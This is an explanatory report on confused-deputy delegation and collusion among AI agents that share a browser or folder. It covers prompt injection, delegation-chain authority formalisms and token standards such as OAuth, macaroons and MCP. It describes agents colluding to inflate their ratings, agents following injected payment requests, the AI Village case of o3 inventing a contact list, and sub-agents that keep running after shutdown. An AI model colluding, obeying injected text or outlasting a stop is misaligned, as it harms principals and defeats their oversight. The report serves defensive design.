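# Collusion and confused delegation among AI agents that share a browser or workspace

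## Agents, shared workspaces and borrowed authority

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to open web pages, run commands, edit files and send e-mail. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Offices and software teams now run several agents side by side, often in the same browser or folder, which can lead to two kinds of failure. First, agents can cooperate in ways that no principal intended. This is called collusion when it benefits the agents and harms someone else. Second, an agent can carry out a request that nobody with authority made, because the request came through another agent and looked like ordinary work. Security engineers call a program in that position a confused deputy, a term that dates from 1988.

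Collusion and confused delegation have a common cause. A shared folder or browser passes instructions and data from one agent to the next without the authority behind them, meaning who asked, for whom, and how far the permission went. Authority is what a principal has permitted for a task, and it is usually much narrower than what the agent's credentials technically allow. For example, a plumber with the key to a house can walk into the bedroom, even though the owner let him in only to mend the boiler.

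### How agents come to share things

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. The harness, software around the model, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new text. The scaffold, also software, supplies tools and memory. The agent works in a loop, planning a step, taking it and checking the outcome before planning the next. One design can run as many separate instances, each with its own context, which is the text available to the model at that moment.

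An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents, called sub-agents. The principal sends the orchestrator a request, and the orchestrator writes each sub-agent a message describing its part. Each sub-agent then runs its own loop on that message and sends text back. Unless it can look elsewhere, a sub-agent has no access to anything the orchestrator left out. The series of hand-offs from the principal to the system that finally carries out the action is called a delegation chain.

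Reid and colleagues give an example of how information can be lost between agents without any attack. A contractor asks a company chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes a plain-text summary to a second agent that makes bookings. The summary is accurate but omits the departure airport and fare class. The booking agent assumes that the contractor, like most travelling staff, is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

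Few organisations build such chains on purpose. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 (a snapshot, not a survey), they found that deliberately connected agents were rare outside coding tools, where one agent may start several workers to handle sub-tasks in parallel. But much of the sharing is unplanned, because agents that serve different employees can still come into contact through the documents, calendars and codebases those employees share.

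Confused delegation can easily happen in a browser. A browser profile is the data a browser keeps for one user, including open tabs, saved passwords, a downloads folder and, most importantly, logged-in sessions. The web's underlying protocol is mostly stateless, which means that a server treats each request independently. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), a draft internet standard, describes cookies as state that a server stores in the browser so that a session can continue across requests. The user logs in once, and the browser then attaches the site's cookie to the requests it sends there. An agent that drives the browser can use every such session, including one with the user's bank. If two agents drive it, the cookie does not show the site which of them clicked, or whether the user did.

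A shared workspace is any place that several agents can read from and write to, such as a folder, a code repository, a forum or a package server (a store from which programs fetch software components). It may hold passwords, access keys and memory files, which are notes that an agent writes for its own later runs and that other agents can find.

Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days while people repeatedly told them that there was no list. The file had no provenance, which is a record of who made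 a piece of data or gave an instruction, and on what evidence.

Sharing a login also removes the record of who did what. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, compares it to a night club member telling a friend his secret entry code. The member cannot withdraw her access without changing his own code, and the club cannot tell which of them came in. The report calls this impersonation. Under delegation, as the report defines it, the friend has her own permission, which the member can revoke separately and the club can use to trace her visits. Her permission can also be narrower than his. Attenuation means narrowing permissions at each hand-off, so that a delegate never holds more than the delegator passed on. By these definitions, two agents using one logged-in browser profile are impersonating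 their principal, however carefully their instructions are worded.

### The compiler and the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he called a "nearly true story" about a lost billing file at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive its optional debugging output. Hardy's team also wanted the compiler to gather statistics on how people used the programming language and store them in a file in SYSX, so they gave it permission to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler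 was allowed to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when the team granted the compiler its licence. Checking file names would not have helped much either. If the compiler wrote only to the user's own directory, users could not send output to other places where they had good reason to send it. A ban on writing to SYSX would shut out anyone with a legitimate right to write there. A ban on the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The problem was that the compiler, which in Hardy's phrase "serves two masters", held one authority from the user who ran it and another from its licence, and had no way to state which one a particular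 write relied on.

Authority of this sort is called ambient because it applies to everything a program does, without the program specifying which permission it is using or for whom. The program names a file and an operation, and the system checks only which program made the request. Most computers still work this way, since a program ordinarily runs with all the permissions of the user who started it.

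Tymshare first tried a patch, a new system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities. But some applications soon needed more than two, and access to files was not the only kind of permission involved. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and authorise their holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would hand it another for the place where the debugging output should go. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it, so he could not make the compiler write there just by naming the file. Hardy was senior architect of Key Logic when he wrote this, and the company's KeyKOS system rested on capabilities. His remarks on how small and fast such systems are should therefore be treated with some caution, though his diagnosis of the compiler does not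 depend on them.

Browsers later had the same problem as the compiler. Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues described in 2013 how attacks on websites exploit cookies as ambient authority and turn the browser into a confused deputy. Another site's page triggers a request, and the browser sends the user's session cookie with it. *ACLs Don't* (2009) blames access lists themselves, which set out who may do what to which file. It argues that such lists cannot produce correct decisions once an interaction involves more than two parties, because information needed for the decision gets lost as messages pass along. An interaction between a user, an orchestrator and a sub-agent involves three parties.

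### Text that a model takes for an order

Because a language model receives everything as text, it can mistake data for a command, which Hardy's compiler never did with file names. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV that tells the model to approve him, and the model may comply.

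His title makes a comparison with an older attack, in which a visitor to a website enters database commands where the site expected, say, a surname. Engineers prevent that attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database cannot treat the data as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation. It takes in one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token, and the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV are both part of that sequence. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or mark the untrusted passages as data. David C thinks these measures make a successful attack less likely, but that it is "very possible" nobody will ever fully solve the problem. He bases this on how the models work, not on a measured failure rate. He proposes treating a language model as an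 "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting what it can do when somebody succeeds in confusing it.

An unauthorised request between agents can arise from an honest hand-off, with no attacker involved. Reid and colleagues describe a confused deputy in this setting as an agent that has a permission, is asked to use it by an agent that lacks it, and acts because it treats the request as sanctioned. They consider language models especially prone to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever writes the prompt. Prompt injection is a way for an unauthorised instruction to reach an agent, while the confused deputy problem concerns whose permissions are used to carry it out, so the two can occur together or separately.

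### Three agents in one office

Suppose a small surveying firm runs three agents. One answers email, one buys supplies, and one keeps the books and pays bills through the firm's online bank. All three share a browser profile and a folder. The owner is their principal and checks on them twice a week.

A user has told her e-mail agent to file invoices in a shared folder, and her bookkeeping agent to pay those that match an order. When an invoice for printer paper arrives, the e-mail agent files it and the bookkeeping agent pays it. She authorized this cooperation, and it is the reason she has agents.

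The agents also keep closing each other's browser tabs. One of them starts a list of the tabs in use, saved as a text file in the folder, and the other two begin to read it and add their own lines. Nobody asked for the file, and the owner doesn't know it exists. It probably saves her money, but it is still unsanctioned coordination, which means cooperation between agents that their principals did not intend, whether or not it does harm.

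Now suppose the owner has the bookkeeping agent check the purchasing agent's orders against the budget, while the purchasing agent checks that the monthly accounts are complete. She rates both by the number of jobs they close without a query. After some weeks, each approves whatever the other submits. Both ratings go up, but the firm ends up with incomplete accounts and more toner than it can afford. The agents are colluding. Collusion is unsanctioned coordination that benefits the cooperating agents, even if only with a better score, at the expense of a principal, the joint task or a third party.

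One agent can mislead another without colluding with it. For example, a supplier e-mails a firm to ask whether it could pay early. The e-mail agent shortens this to "pay early" in a note in the shared folder, and the bookkeeping agent finds the note among genuine instructions and sends the money. The agents have no arrangement, and neither gains anything. The bookkeeping agent is a confused deputy because it uses its own access to the bank on behalf of a supplier who has none. If the supplier had worded the e-mail to cause the payment, the e-mail would also be a prompt injection.

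The bank's records would look much the same for the toner and the early payment. In both cases, money left the account under valid credentials and against the owner's wishes. To tell the two apart, she would need to know who asked for what, and on whose authority.

Calling the toner affair collusion describes what the agents did and leaves open whether they had any intent or awareness. Reid and colleagues make the same reservation: when they write that agents plan or collude, they mean a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and do not imply human-like understanding or intent. The bookkeeping agent may have kept approving orders only because a long run of approvals in its context made another approval the most likely continuation, though the firm lost money either way.

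Matching behaviour does not prove coordination. Two agents that approve the same bad invoice may never have influenced each other. Agents that run on the same model tend to share its blind spots, and even different models make the same mistakes more often than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of over 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

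### Kinds of evidence

Work on these failures in AI agents is recent. Hardy's story dates from 1988, but the term "prompt injection" goes back only to 2022, and most of the studies of agents that Reid and colleagues cite appeared in 2025 or 2026, many as preprints. The kinds of evidence also vary widely. Formal analyses work out what must follow if a delegation chain has certain properties, and reviews of standards compare what technical specifications require with what agents need. In the laboratory, researchers stage attacks that pass from agent to agent, or set up conditions in which agents might collude. These experiments can show that a failure is possible, but they reveal little about how often it happens in an ordinary office. Live trials and vulnerability reports are closer to real use but usually lack a comparison group. The evidence also includes reconstructions of two incidents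 from 2026, one on an OpenAI package server and one on a German wiki. Tests of defences cover only the attacks that the testers thought to try.

Even the terminology is still being worked out. Bucci and colleagues' draft on what delegation should mean for agents is at version 0.1 and has a placeholder for an abstract.

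## Formal analysis of how a delegation chain loses authority

To tell collusion from a misread note, the owner of the surveying firm needed to know who had asked for the payment and whether that person had any right to ask. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact formal definition of the confused deputy, which a program could in principle use to answer both questions.

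They treat anything that supplies information to an agent as a source, including users, files, tools and the agent itself. A set called R holds the permissions, each written as an ordered pair. If (Ann, Ann's calendar) is in R, Ann may use her calendar. If (Ann, Bob's calendar) is not in R, she may not use Bob's. A confused deputy occurs when an agent's action reaches a resource, the target, and both of these statements are true:

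(user, target) ∉ R

(agent, target) ∈ R

The user is the logged-in person who started the task. The sign ∈ means "is a member of" and ∉ means "is not a member of". In words, the user has no right to the resource, but the agent does, and the agent acts. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks a company agent for everyone's salary. He has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it carries out administrative tasks there. If the agent runs the query, the employee gets salary data that the access rules deny him.

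This can happen without an attacker or a false identity. Siu and colleagues class it as a breach of what they call source authorization, but their formula for that property requires only that either the instruction came from someone who has logged in or the action serves the task. The employee has logged in, so checking his identity more carefully would not help.

Taken literally, the condition also covers legitimate behavior. Hardy's compiler was supposed to write to a statistics file that its users could not write to, and a payment gateway is supposed to move money through banking systems that its customers may not access. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) adds the requirement that the deputy act as a consequence of the user's request, and it counts the right to cause an operation as well as the right to perform it. The gateway is acting legitimately because a customer has the right to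 cause a payment. The compiler records statistics for its own purposes, not because a user requested it. Overwriting the billing file still meets the condition, because the user chose that file as the target and had no right to cause a write to it.

The condition also misses some cases. If a business owner asks an agent only to read invoices and it pays one from her account, the condition does not hold, because she may make that payment herself and (user, target) is therefore in R. R records what she may do in general, not the narrower authority she gave the agent for this task. Gallo's model accounts for this difference by having whoever makes a request select a subset of her privileges, and only that subset is passed on with the request.

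*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines a confused deputy differently, as an agent manipulated by injected content into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. This definition covers an unwanted payment prompted by a stranger's message but not the salary query, which involves no injected content. Anyone comparing counts of confused deputies needs to check which definition each count uses.

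### An invoice, hop by hop

Siu and colleagues' framework covers one agent acting for one user, and they say that R would need to be extended to describe delegation chains. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes such a chain in words. A user lets an orchestrator summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a side effect, such as a payment. The orchestrator passes the request, but not the read-only limit, to a finance sub-agent. The last service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

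Writing permissions as sets makes it easier to see where the limit disappears. The table below fills in plausible permissions for Surapani and colleagues' path. K is what a party's credentials technically allow, and C is the authority that should accompany this task.

| Party | Credentials | Authority for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | K₀ = {read inbox, send mail, pay bills} | C₀ = {read inbox} |
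| Orchestrator | K₁ = {read inbox, draft replies} | C₁ = {read inbox} |
| Finance sub-agent | K₂ = {read ledger, pay bills} | C₂ = at most {read inbox} |
| Sender of the message | {deliver mail} | none |

The owner's request reaches the orchestrator with its limit intact, so C₁ equals C₀. The orchestrator then opens the message. The sender has no authority over the owner's account, so reading the message adds nothing to C₁. But the orchestrator's context now contains the sender's request as well as the owner's.

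The loss occurs at the next hop. Attenuation requires that C₂ contain nothing that C₁ lacks, so C₂ cannot include paying bills. But the orchestrator sends the sub-agent only a text request to settle an invoice, with no set attached. The sub-agent can then judge what it may do only from its own credentials, K₂, which include paying bills. The payment service checks K₂, finds "pay bills", and makes the payment.

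Under Gallo's rule, the service would instead check whether the operation is in C₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂, the set of operations common to all three sets. "Pay bills" is not in C₀, so no later hop can add it to the intersection, and the service would reject the operation.

Gallo's rule intersects authority, not credentials. K₀, K₁ and K₂ have nothing in common, so a service that intersected credentials would refuse every request from this chain, even one for a payment the owner had asked for. The obvious workaround would be to give the orchestrator a bank login, which it should not have. Under Gallo's rule, the orchestrator can carry the owner's authority to cause a payment without being able to pay anything itself. The agent that makes the payment still needs a working credential.

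| What happens | Service checks only the last agent | Service checks the intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Owner asks for a summary; a message asks for payment | Pays | Refuses |
| Owner asks for her bills to be paid; agent pays one | Pays | Pays |
| Owner asks for her bills to be paid; a message adds a false one | Pays | Pays |

The last row shows the weak point of the intersection rule. The rule limits which operations a chain can perform, but a false bill requires the same operation as a real one. The owner could narrow her permission to bills that match an order, but then someone has to define what counts as a match. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which attributes much of the problem to delegation without attenuation, proves a similar limit for data leaks through a channel that the task legitimately uses.

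Gallo proves that a better credential cannot fix the simpler check, which looks only at the operation and the resource and tests whether the agent holds a permission for them. A payment the owner requested and a payment a stranger requested give this check the same input, (pay, account), so it must allow both or block both. Tying the credential to one device or one agent does not change this, because it establishes only who is presenting the credential. To separate the two payments, a check has to use some information about where each request came from, even if that is just a one-time number issued with the original task.

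*AgentCap* (2026) describes a check that starts with the last agent and works back to the original grant. At every hop, it tests whether the delegator signed the hand-off, whether the permission narrowed, and whether anyone has revoked it. If any test fails, the whole chain is invalid.

Where the check happens also matters. Surapani and colleagues work through a second case, in which a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings and an invitation contains an instruction to send salary information to an outside address. A check at the e-mail service receives a valid credential and an outside address but no record of the chain, so it must either refuse all outside mail or let this message through. A check inside the orchestrator can compare the message with the original request, but a sub-agent can bypass it by calling the e-mail tool directly. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system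 needs checks in both places.

### A folder that joins two safe agents

Even a perfect record of every delegation would miss some leaks, because agents that share a workspace can pass information without delegating anything. Suppose one agent can read a firm's private files and write to a shared folder, but has no internet access. A second agent can't open the private files, but it can read the folder and post to the firm's public website. Each agent would pass a security review by itself, yet together they could publish the private files.

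The first agent's task is to put weekly summaries in the folder, and the second's is to publish what it finds there. If a summary contains a client's address, the address goes from the private files to the folder and then to the website. Both agents stay within their permissions and carry out tasks that someone with authority gave them. Intersecting authority along each chain does not prevent this, because the data passed between two separate chains, each of which is sound.

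In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) gives a small proof that safety checks on single agents cannot rule out forbidden outcomes that agents reach together. Suppose a forbidden outcome f requires two capabilities, u₁ and u₂. An agent with only one of them cannot reach f, but two agents that combine them can. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the method, but he acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Similar results exist for logic programs, and security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades.

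He also argues that a graph of pairwise links cannot represent the problem. This is true if the graph's nodes are capabilities. If the nodes are instead the places that can hold data, the leak is a path from the private files through the folder to the website, and a simple path-finding program would find it. But someone has to draw the graph for the whole office, including the folder.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a related result by contradiction. Suppose agents come in matching halves, each harmless with every partner except its other half, and an inspector has a list of approved agents such that a system is safe exactly when all its members are on the list. Every half must be on the list, because each forms a safe system with some partner. But then both halves of a matching pair are on the list, and together they are unsafe, so no such list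 can exist. The paper notes that a monitor with access to every agent's context would reduce some of these cases to checking a single agent. However, the agents may belong to different parties, so there may be no monitor with that access.

The number of possible connections also grows quickly. Among n agents there are n × (n − 1) directed pairs, counting A passing something to B separately from B passing something to A. Five agents have 20 such pairs, and 1,200 agents have 1,438,800. A shared folder connects every pair with only two permissions per agent, one to read and one to write, or 2,400 permissions for 1,200 agents. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the larger group's pairs, working around the clock, would need about two years and nine months. Pairs are also only the simplest case, because some leaks need three or more agents.

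A single agent can create a version of the same problem. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with permission to read a calendar, location data, e-mail and contacts may infer relationships that are not apparent from any one of these alone. They found no mechanism in the 89 sources they reviewed that limits how much an agent may piece together relative to its task.

### Authority that ends while the work goes on

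The sets above stay fixed, but owners cancel tasks and change their minds. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that continue to run after someone has terminated the supervisor that launched them. Suppose a firm's orchestrator launches a purchasing sub-agent at 11:55, with its own credentials and a message saying what to buy. At noon the firm's owner stops the orchestrator because it has started ordering the wrong paper. At 12:05 the sub-agent still has the same message and credentials, so a supplier's website that checks only the last agent in the chain takes the order.

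Checking the whole chain helps only if the system records the termination as a loss of authority. If stopping the orchestrator empties its set (C₁ = ∅), every intersection that includes C₁ is also empty, and all the agents below it lose their authority at once. If the system keeps using the set from 11:55, the order goes through. *AgentCap* combines the two approaches. It uses a snapshot from the moment of delegation to check whether a permission was properly narrowed, but it checks revocation afresh and never relies on an earlier finding that the chain was valid.

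Emptying the set would also cancel a whole night's work if a supervisor handed it out and then exited normally, so the system has to distinguish an agent that has finished from one that somebody has stopped. An empty set also doesn't stop any agent from running. The purchasing sub-agent can still use computing time and write to any folder where nothing checks its authority. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal down to its sub-agents, that every agent have a time limit in case the signal never arrives, and that the platform cap how many sub-agents can run at once.

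Permissions can also change while every agent is still properly supervised. At 9:00 an owner authorises payment of a batch of bills, and at 9:20 she withdraws the permission because a supplier has gone bankrupt. When the finance sub-agent reaches that supplier's bill at 9:30, the payment will go through if permission was checked only at the start of the task. Reid and colleagues say that in long delegation chains a revocation must interrupt the agents while they are working.

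Expiry dates on credentials are a poor substitute. As Surapani and colleagues note, a credential that expires at a set time can outlast the task it was issued for or run out halfway through. An action that was proper as the first step may also be improper as the fiftieth. But an owner who is asked to approve every step again tends to tire of the prompts and grant a broad permission that the system remembers.

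Gallo leaves open how much a revocation should stop. A designer must decide whether it blocks only new hand-offs, also cancels those that no agent has yet acted on, or stops the entire chain. The mathematics does not determine the answer, and the right choice may differ between a half-finished summary and a half-finished bank transfer. Even a recent check can be out of date by the time an agent acts. Siu and colleagues mention a case in which an agent verifies who owns a file, but someone replaces the file before the agent uses it.

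### How much of this is ordinary access control

Much of the literature accepts that none of this is new. Surapani and colleagues state that no individual principle in their review is new. These principles include giving programs no more permission than they need and checking each access at the moment of use. Siu and colleagues describe R as the standard notion of access control, adapted to agents. Attenuation comes from work on capabilities, the approach Hardy preferred.

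These established rules still work when the deputy is a language model. In Surapani and colleagues' meeting example, the system can refuse to fetch the salary record because the authority to read a calendar does not cover the personnel database. It does not need to recognise the invitation's text as malicious. Applying these rules alone would prevent many of the failures described here.

The information these rules need, though, is harder to get when the deputy is a language model. One requirement, for example, is that the deputy act as a consequence of the request. In Hardy's compiler, the billing file's name arrived as a separate argument, and a programmer could follow it through the code to the line that wrote the file. In an agent's context, requests and data are both text, so a programmer can't trace a request to an action in this way. Siu and colleagues' framework relies on a function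 that identifies which inputs acted as instructions for a given action. They call building this function an open interpretability problem, because nobody can yet reliably trace a model's output to its causes, and they describe current methods as coarse approximations.

Gallo's model has the same gap where it lets an agent start a new chain under its own permissions, as the compiler did when it wrote its statistics. He acknowledges that an agent under hostile influence could treat a stranger's request as its own and start a new chain for it. Every set of permissions would still narrow properly along that chain, but the chain would begin with the wrong party.

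Someone also has to write C₀. Hardy's user named a file, but an agent's user states a goal, such as "triage these tickets", and whoever turns that goal into a list of operations decides what the whole chain may do. If a model does it, a misunderstanding or an injected sentence can enlarge the list before the first check, and every check will then enforce the wrong set.

A similar difficulty arises with capabilities. They solved the compiler's problem because the user handed over the reference along with the request. An e-mailed sentence that asks an agent to pay a bill includes no such reference, so the agent has to interpret the sentence to choose among the references it already holds. Gallo accepts that capabilities prevent the classic one-step case, but he is concerned that an agent may keep a capability and later use it for a different request.

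A language model is also a less predictable deputy than Hardy's compiler, which would have overwritten the billing file every time it was given the file's name. A model may comply with an injected request once and ignore it the next time, so a test that finds no failure is weaker evidence than it would be for a compiler. The objection is right about the rules, but supplying them with correct inputs is harder than the objection implies.

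A proof cannot establish how often these failures happen. When Gallo calls the confused deputy impossible under his model, he means that no valid chain can contain one, assuming that nobody forges the evidence or compromises the checker. An agent may still attempt the action, and a service that does not use the model may still carry it out. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 task records from public benchmarks included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such combinations are therefore common in those benchmarks, but the figure does not show that any of them were dangerous.

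The actual rate depends on how often orchestrators drop a limit, how often models obey text they should ignore, and how many offices let their agents share a folder. Reid and colleagues found that real-world data on agent failures remain scarce. Public incident databases mostly capture harms that are already public, and companies that discover less visible failures internally have a reputational reason not to disclose them.

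## Reviews of delegation standards

The standards that agents use to pass permissions to one another are public, though records of agent failures may be scarce. Anyone can therefore check whether the service at the end of a delegation chain would receive information about who made a request, for whom, and within what limits. Most of these reviews start with OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program use a person's account at another service without their password.

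### The owner's token at the bank

Under OAuth, an authorization server issues a token, a short piece of data that a program presents with its requests. The 2020 standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another as a request passes from one program to the next.

Suppose the owner of the surveying firm asks an orchestrator to check her unpaid bills, and the orchestrator gives the job to a finance sub-agent, along with a token. The sub-agent takes this token to the authorization server, adds a second token that proves its own identity, and asks for a new one to use at the bank. The new token might look like this:

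```
{
  "iss": "firm-login-server",
  "aud": "bank",
  "exp": 1791374400,
  "scope": "read-bills",
  "sub": "owner",
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-sub-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

Each entry is called a claim. The "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token, "aud" (audience) identifies the service that should accept it, "exp" gives its expiry time in seconds since 1970, and "scope" lists what it permits. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies the owner, because the agents are working on her behalf. The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, the finance sub-agent. The orchestrator acted earlier, so its name is nested one level down. If the sub-agent handed the job to another agent, that agent would take the outer position and the other two would each move down a level.

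Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor. Jones and colleagues describe all earlier actors as "informational only". The bank can therefore log the orchestrator's name from this history, but it can't refuse a request because of it, even if it has reason to distrust the orchestrator.

The names would not be enough for Gallo's intersection check anyway, because it needs the authority at every hop. The "act" claim holds only identities, and the token has a single scope for the whole chain. If that scope were "pay-bills", the bank could not tell whether the owner had permitted payments or the permission had expanded during delegation.

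A reasonable defence of this design is that the authorization server can narrow the scope each time it issues a new token, so the bank doesn't need to repeat that work. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse, but they leave most such decisions to local policy, including whether the token identifies an actor at all. A sub-agent that submits the owner's token without proof of its own identity can receive only an impersonation token, which identifies only the owner to the bank. An optional claim in the owner's token, "may_act", can name the party allowed to act for her, and the authorization server can check this claim before it issues a new token.

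The standard also leaves cancelling a token to the implementer. The exchange happens once and creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Jones and colleagues say that passing a revocation on to the new token may be desirable, but they do not make it a general feature of the protocol. A sub-agent that kept buying paper after the owner had stopped its supervisor could therefore be using tokens that comply with the standard.

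### Whoever holds the token

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens. Any party that possesses a bearer token can use it without proving anything else (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). This is convenient for developers but poorly suited to a shared workspace. If the finance sub-agent saves its token in a notes file, the e-mail agent can pick it up and read the owner's bills. The bank's log will then show the finance sub-agent, because the "act" claim identifies the agent that obtained the token, whichever agent presents it.

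Two extensions of OAuth, mutual TLS and DPoP, tie a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This works only if each agent keeps its key secret, but agents that run under one user account on the same computer may be able to read each other's keys as well as tokens. *Delegation Without Trust* tested its own design for this weakness and found that a stolen token worked once the thief could also present the victim's identity.

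Tying a token to a key does nothing to narrow it. Macaroons, a design from 2014, are tokens that any holder can narrow and no holder can widen. Suppose the bank has a secret key k and issues the orchestrator a macaroon that permits it to pay bills. The macaroon consists of an identifier m and a signature:

s₀ = H(k, m)

H is a keyed hash, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. Before handing the job to the finance sub-agent, the orchestrator adds a condition c₁, "only invoice 114, up to £60", and uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

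s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)

It then sends the sub-agent m, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. The sub-agent could narrow the permission further by adding "before 5 p.m." in the same way. It can't remove the £60 limit, because a macaroon without that condition needs the signature s₀, which nobody can work out from s₁. The bank knows k, so it can recompute all the signatures. It pays only if the final signature matches and every condition holds.

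A macaroon is valid only if every condition attached to it holds, which has the same effect as intersecting the authority at each hop. An agent can therefore narrow a macaroon without asking an authorization server for a new token. Holders can also narrow tokens in Biscuit, a more recent design. But an orchestrator that forwards its macaroon unchanged passes on all the authority it carries, and anyone who copies a plain macaroon can use it, as with a bearer token.

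### What the agent protocols require

Agents usually encounter these tokens through a protocol such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. The agent's side runs an MCP client, and MCP servers provide access to the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, requires the client to send a bearer token with every web request and the server to reject any token not issued for that server. A firm's billing server must therefore reject a token issued for its calendar server.

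The server also must not pass on the client's token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that needs something from another service to use a separate token from that service's authorization server. This prevents one token from giving access to a series of services, but the rule does not require the new token to identify the agent or the person who started the request. If the new token represents only the MCP server, the server is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, which had its own authority and acted on somebody else's request.

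MCP's rule about confused deputies covers a narrower problem. Some MCP servers connect clients to an outside service and use one fixed identity there for all of them. Such a server must get the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding that client's access request. Otherwise, an attacker's client could obtain a token the user never approved. The rule does not prevent an approved agent from misreading an invoice.

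Other parts of the specification work against narrow permissions. When a token is insufficient, the client should request a new one that combines the permissions it requested earlier with those it needs now, so an agent's authority tends to grow during a task. An agent that starts by reading files, then has to edit one and later send an e-mail, could finish with permission to do all three. Combining permissions keeps the agent from losing one it might need again at the next step, and the authorization server can still refuse the request.

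Authorization is also optional in MCP. Some servers run as local programs and communicate with the agent through the computer's standard input and output. For these servers, the recommendation in the specification is to skip the OAuth procedure and take credentials from the environment (the settings a program receives when it starts), which is close to a standard example of ambient authority.

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents work together without showing each other their plans or tools, so an agent that receives a task has little to judge it by except the message and the credential. In the protocol's 2025 version, the client had to obtain the credential, such as a bearer token, password or access key, outside the protocol and send it in the request's headers. What the receiving agent could learn about the caller's identity therefore depended on the credential scheme that the receiving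 agent's developer had chosen.

The Agentic AI Foundation's list of changes in version 1.0 includes a new task state, AUTH_REQUIRED, which lets an agent stop halfway through a task and ask for permission. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the request travels along the delegation chain until it reaches someone who can decide. This is an improvement over an agent that tries whatever its credentials allow, but the specification deliberately does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone can revoke it. If the owner approves a £40 bill, one developer's software could apply her approval to that bill only, while another's could apply it to every bill that day. AGNTCY has a reason to stress this gap because it makes identity software to fill it.

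### Eight requirements

*Delegation Without Trust* uses a single list of requirements to evaluate standards like these and three popular toolkits for building agents. It examines whether an agent could exceed its delegated authority if an attacker controlled everything the model wrote. Its authors, Dantuluri and Sundi, work for VotalAI, which sells software that enforces limits on agents' authority.

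The table gives their ratings for the toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, for MCP, and for two of the token designs described above.

| Requirement | Three toolkits | MCP | Token exchange | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Authority traceable to a human grant at every hop | Missed | Partly met | Met | Met |
| R2. Each hand-off can only narrow permissions | Missed | Missed | Partly met | Met |
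| R3. Token works only for the program it was issued to | Missed | Partly met | Missed | Partly met |
| R4. Short-lived credentials | Missed | Met | Met | Partly met |
| R5. Automatic replacement of keys and secrets | Missed | Partly met or missed | Missed | Missed |
| R6. Revocation promptly reaches the points that check permissions | Missed | Partly met or missed | Missed | Partly met |
| R7. Tamper-evident record of every privileged action | Missed | Missed or partly met | Partly met | Missed |
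| R8. Software outside the model decides what to allow | Missed | Partly met | Missed | Met |

Dantuluri and Sundi regard R8 as the most important, because a model that controls access will grant it once an attacker controls the model.

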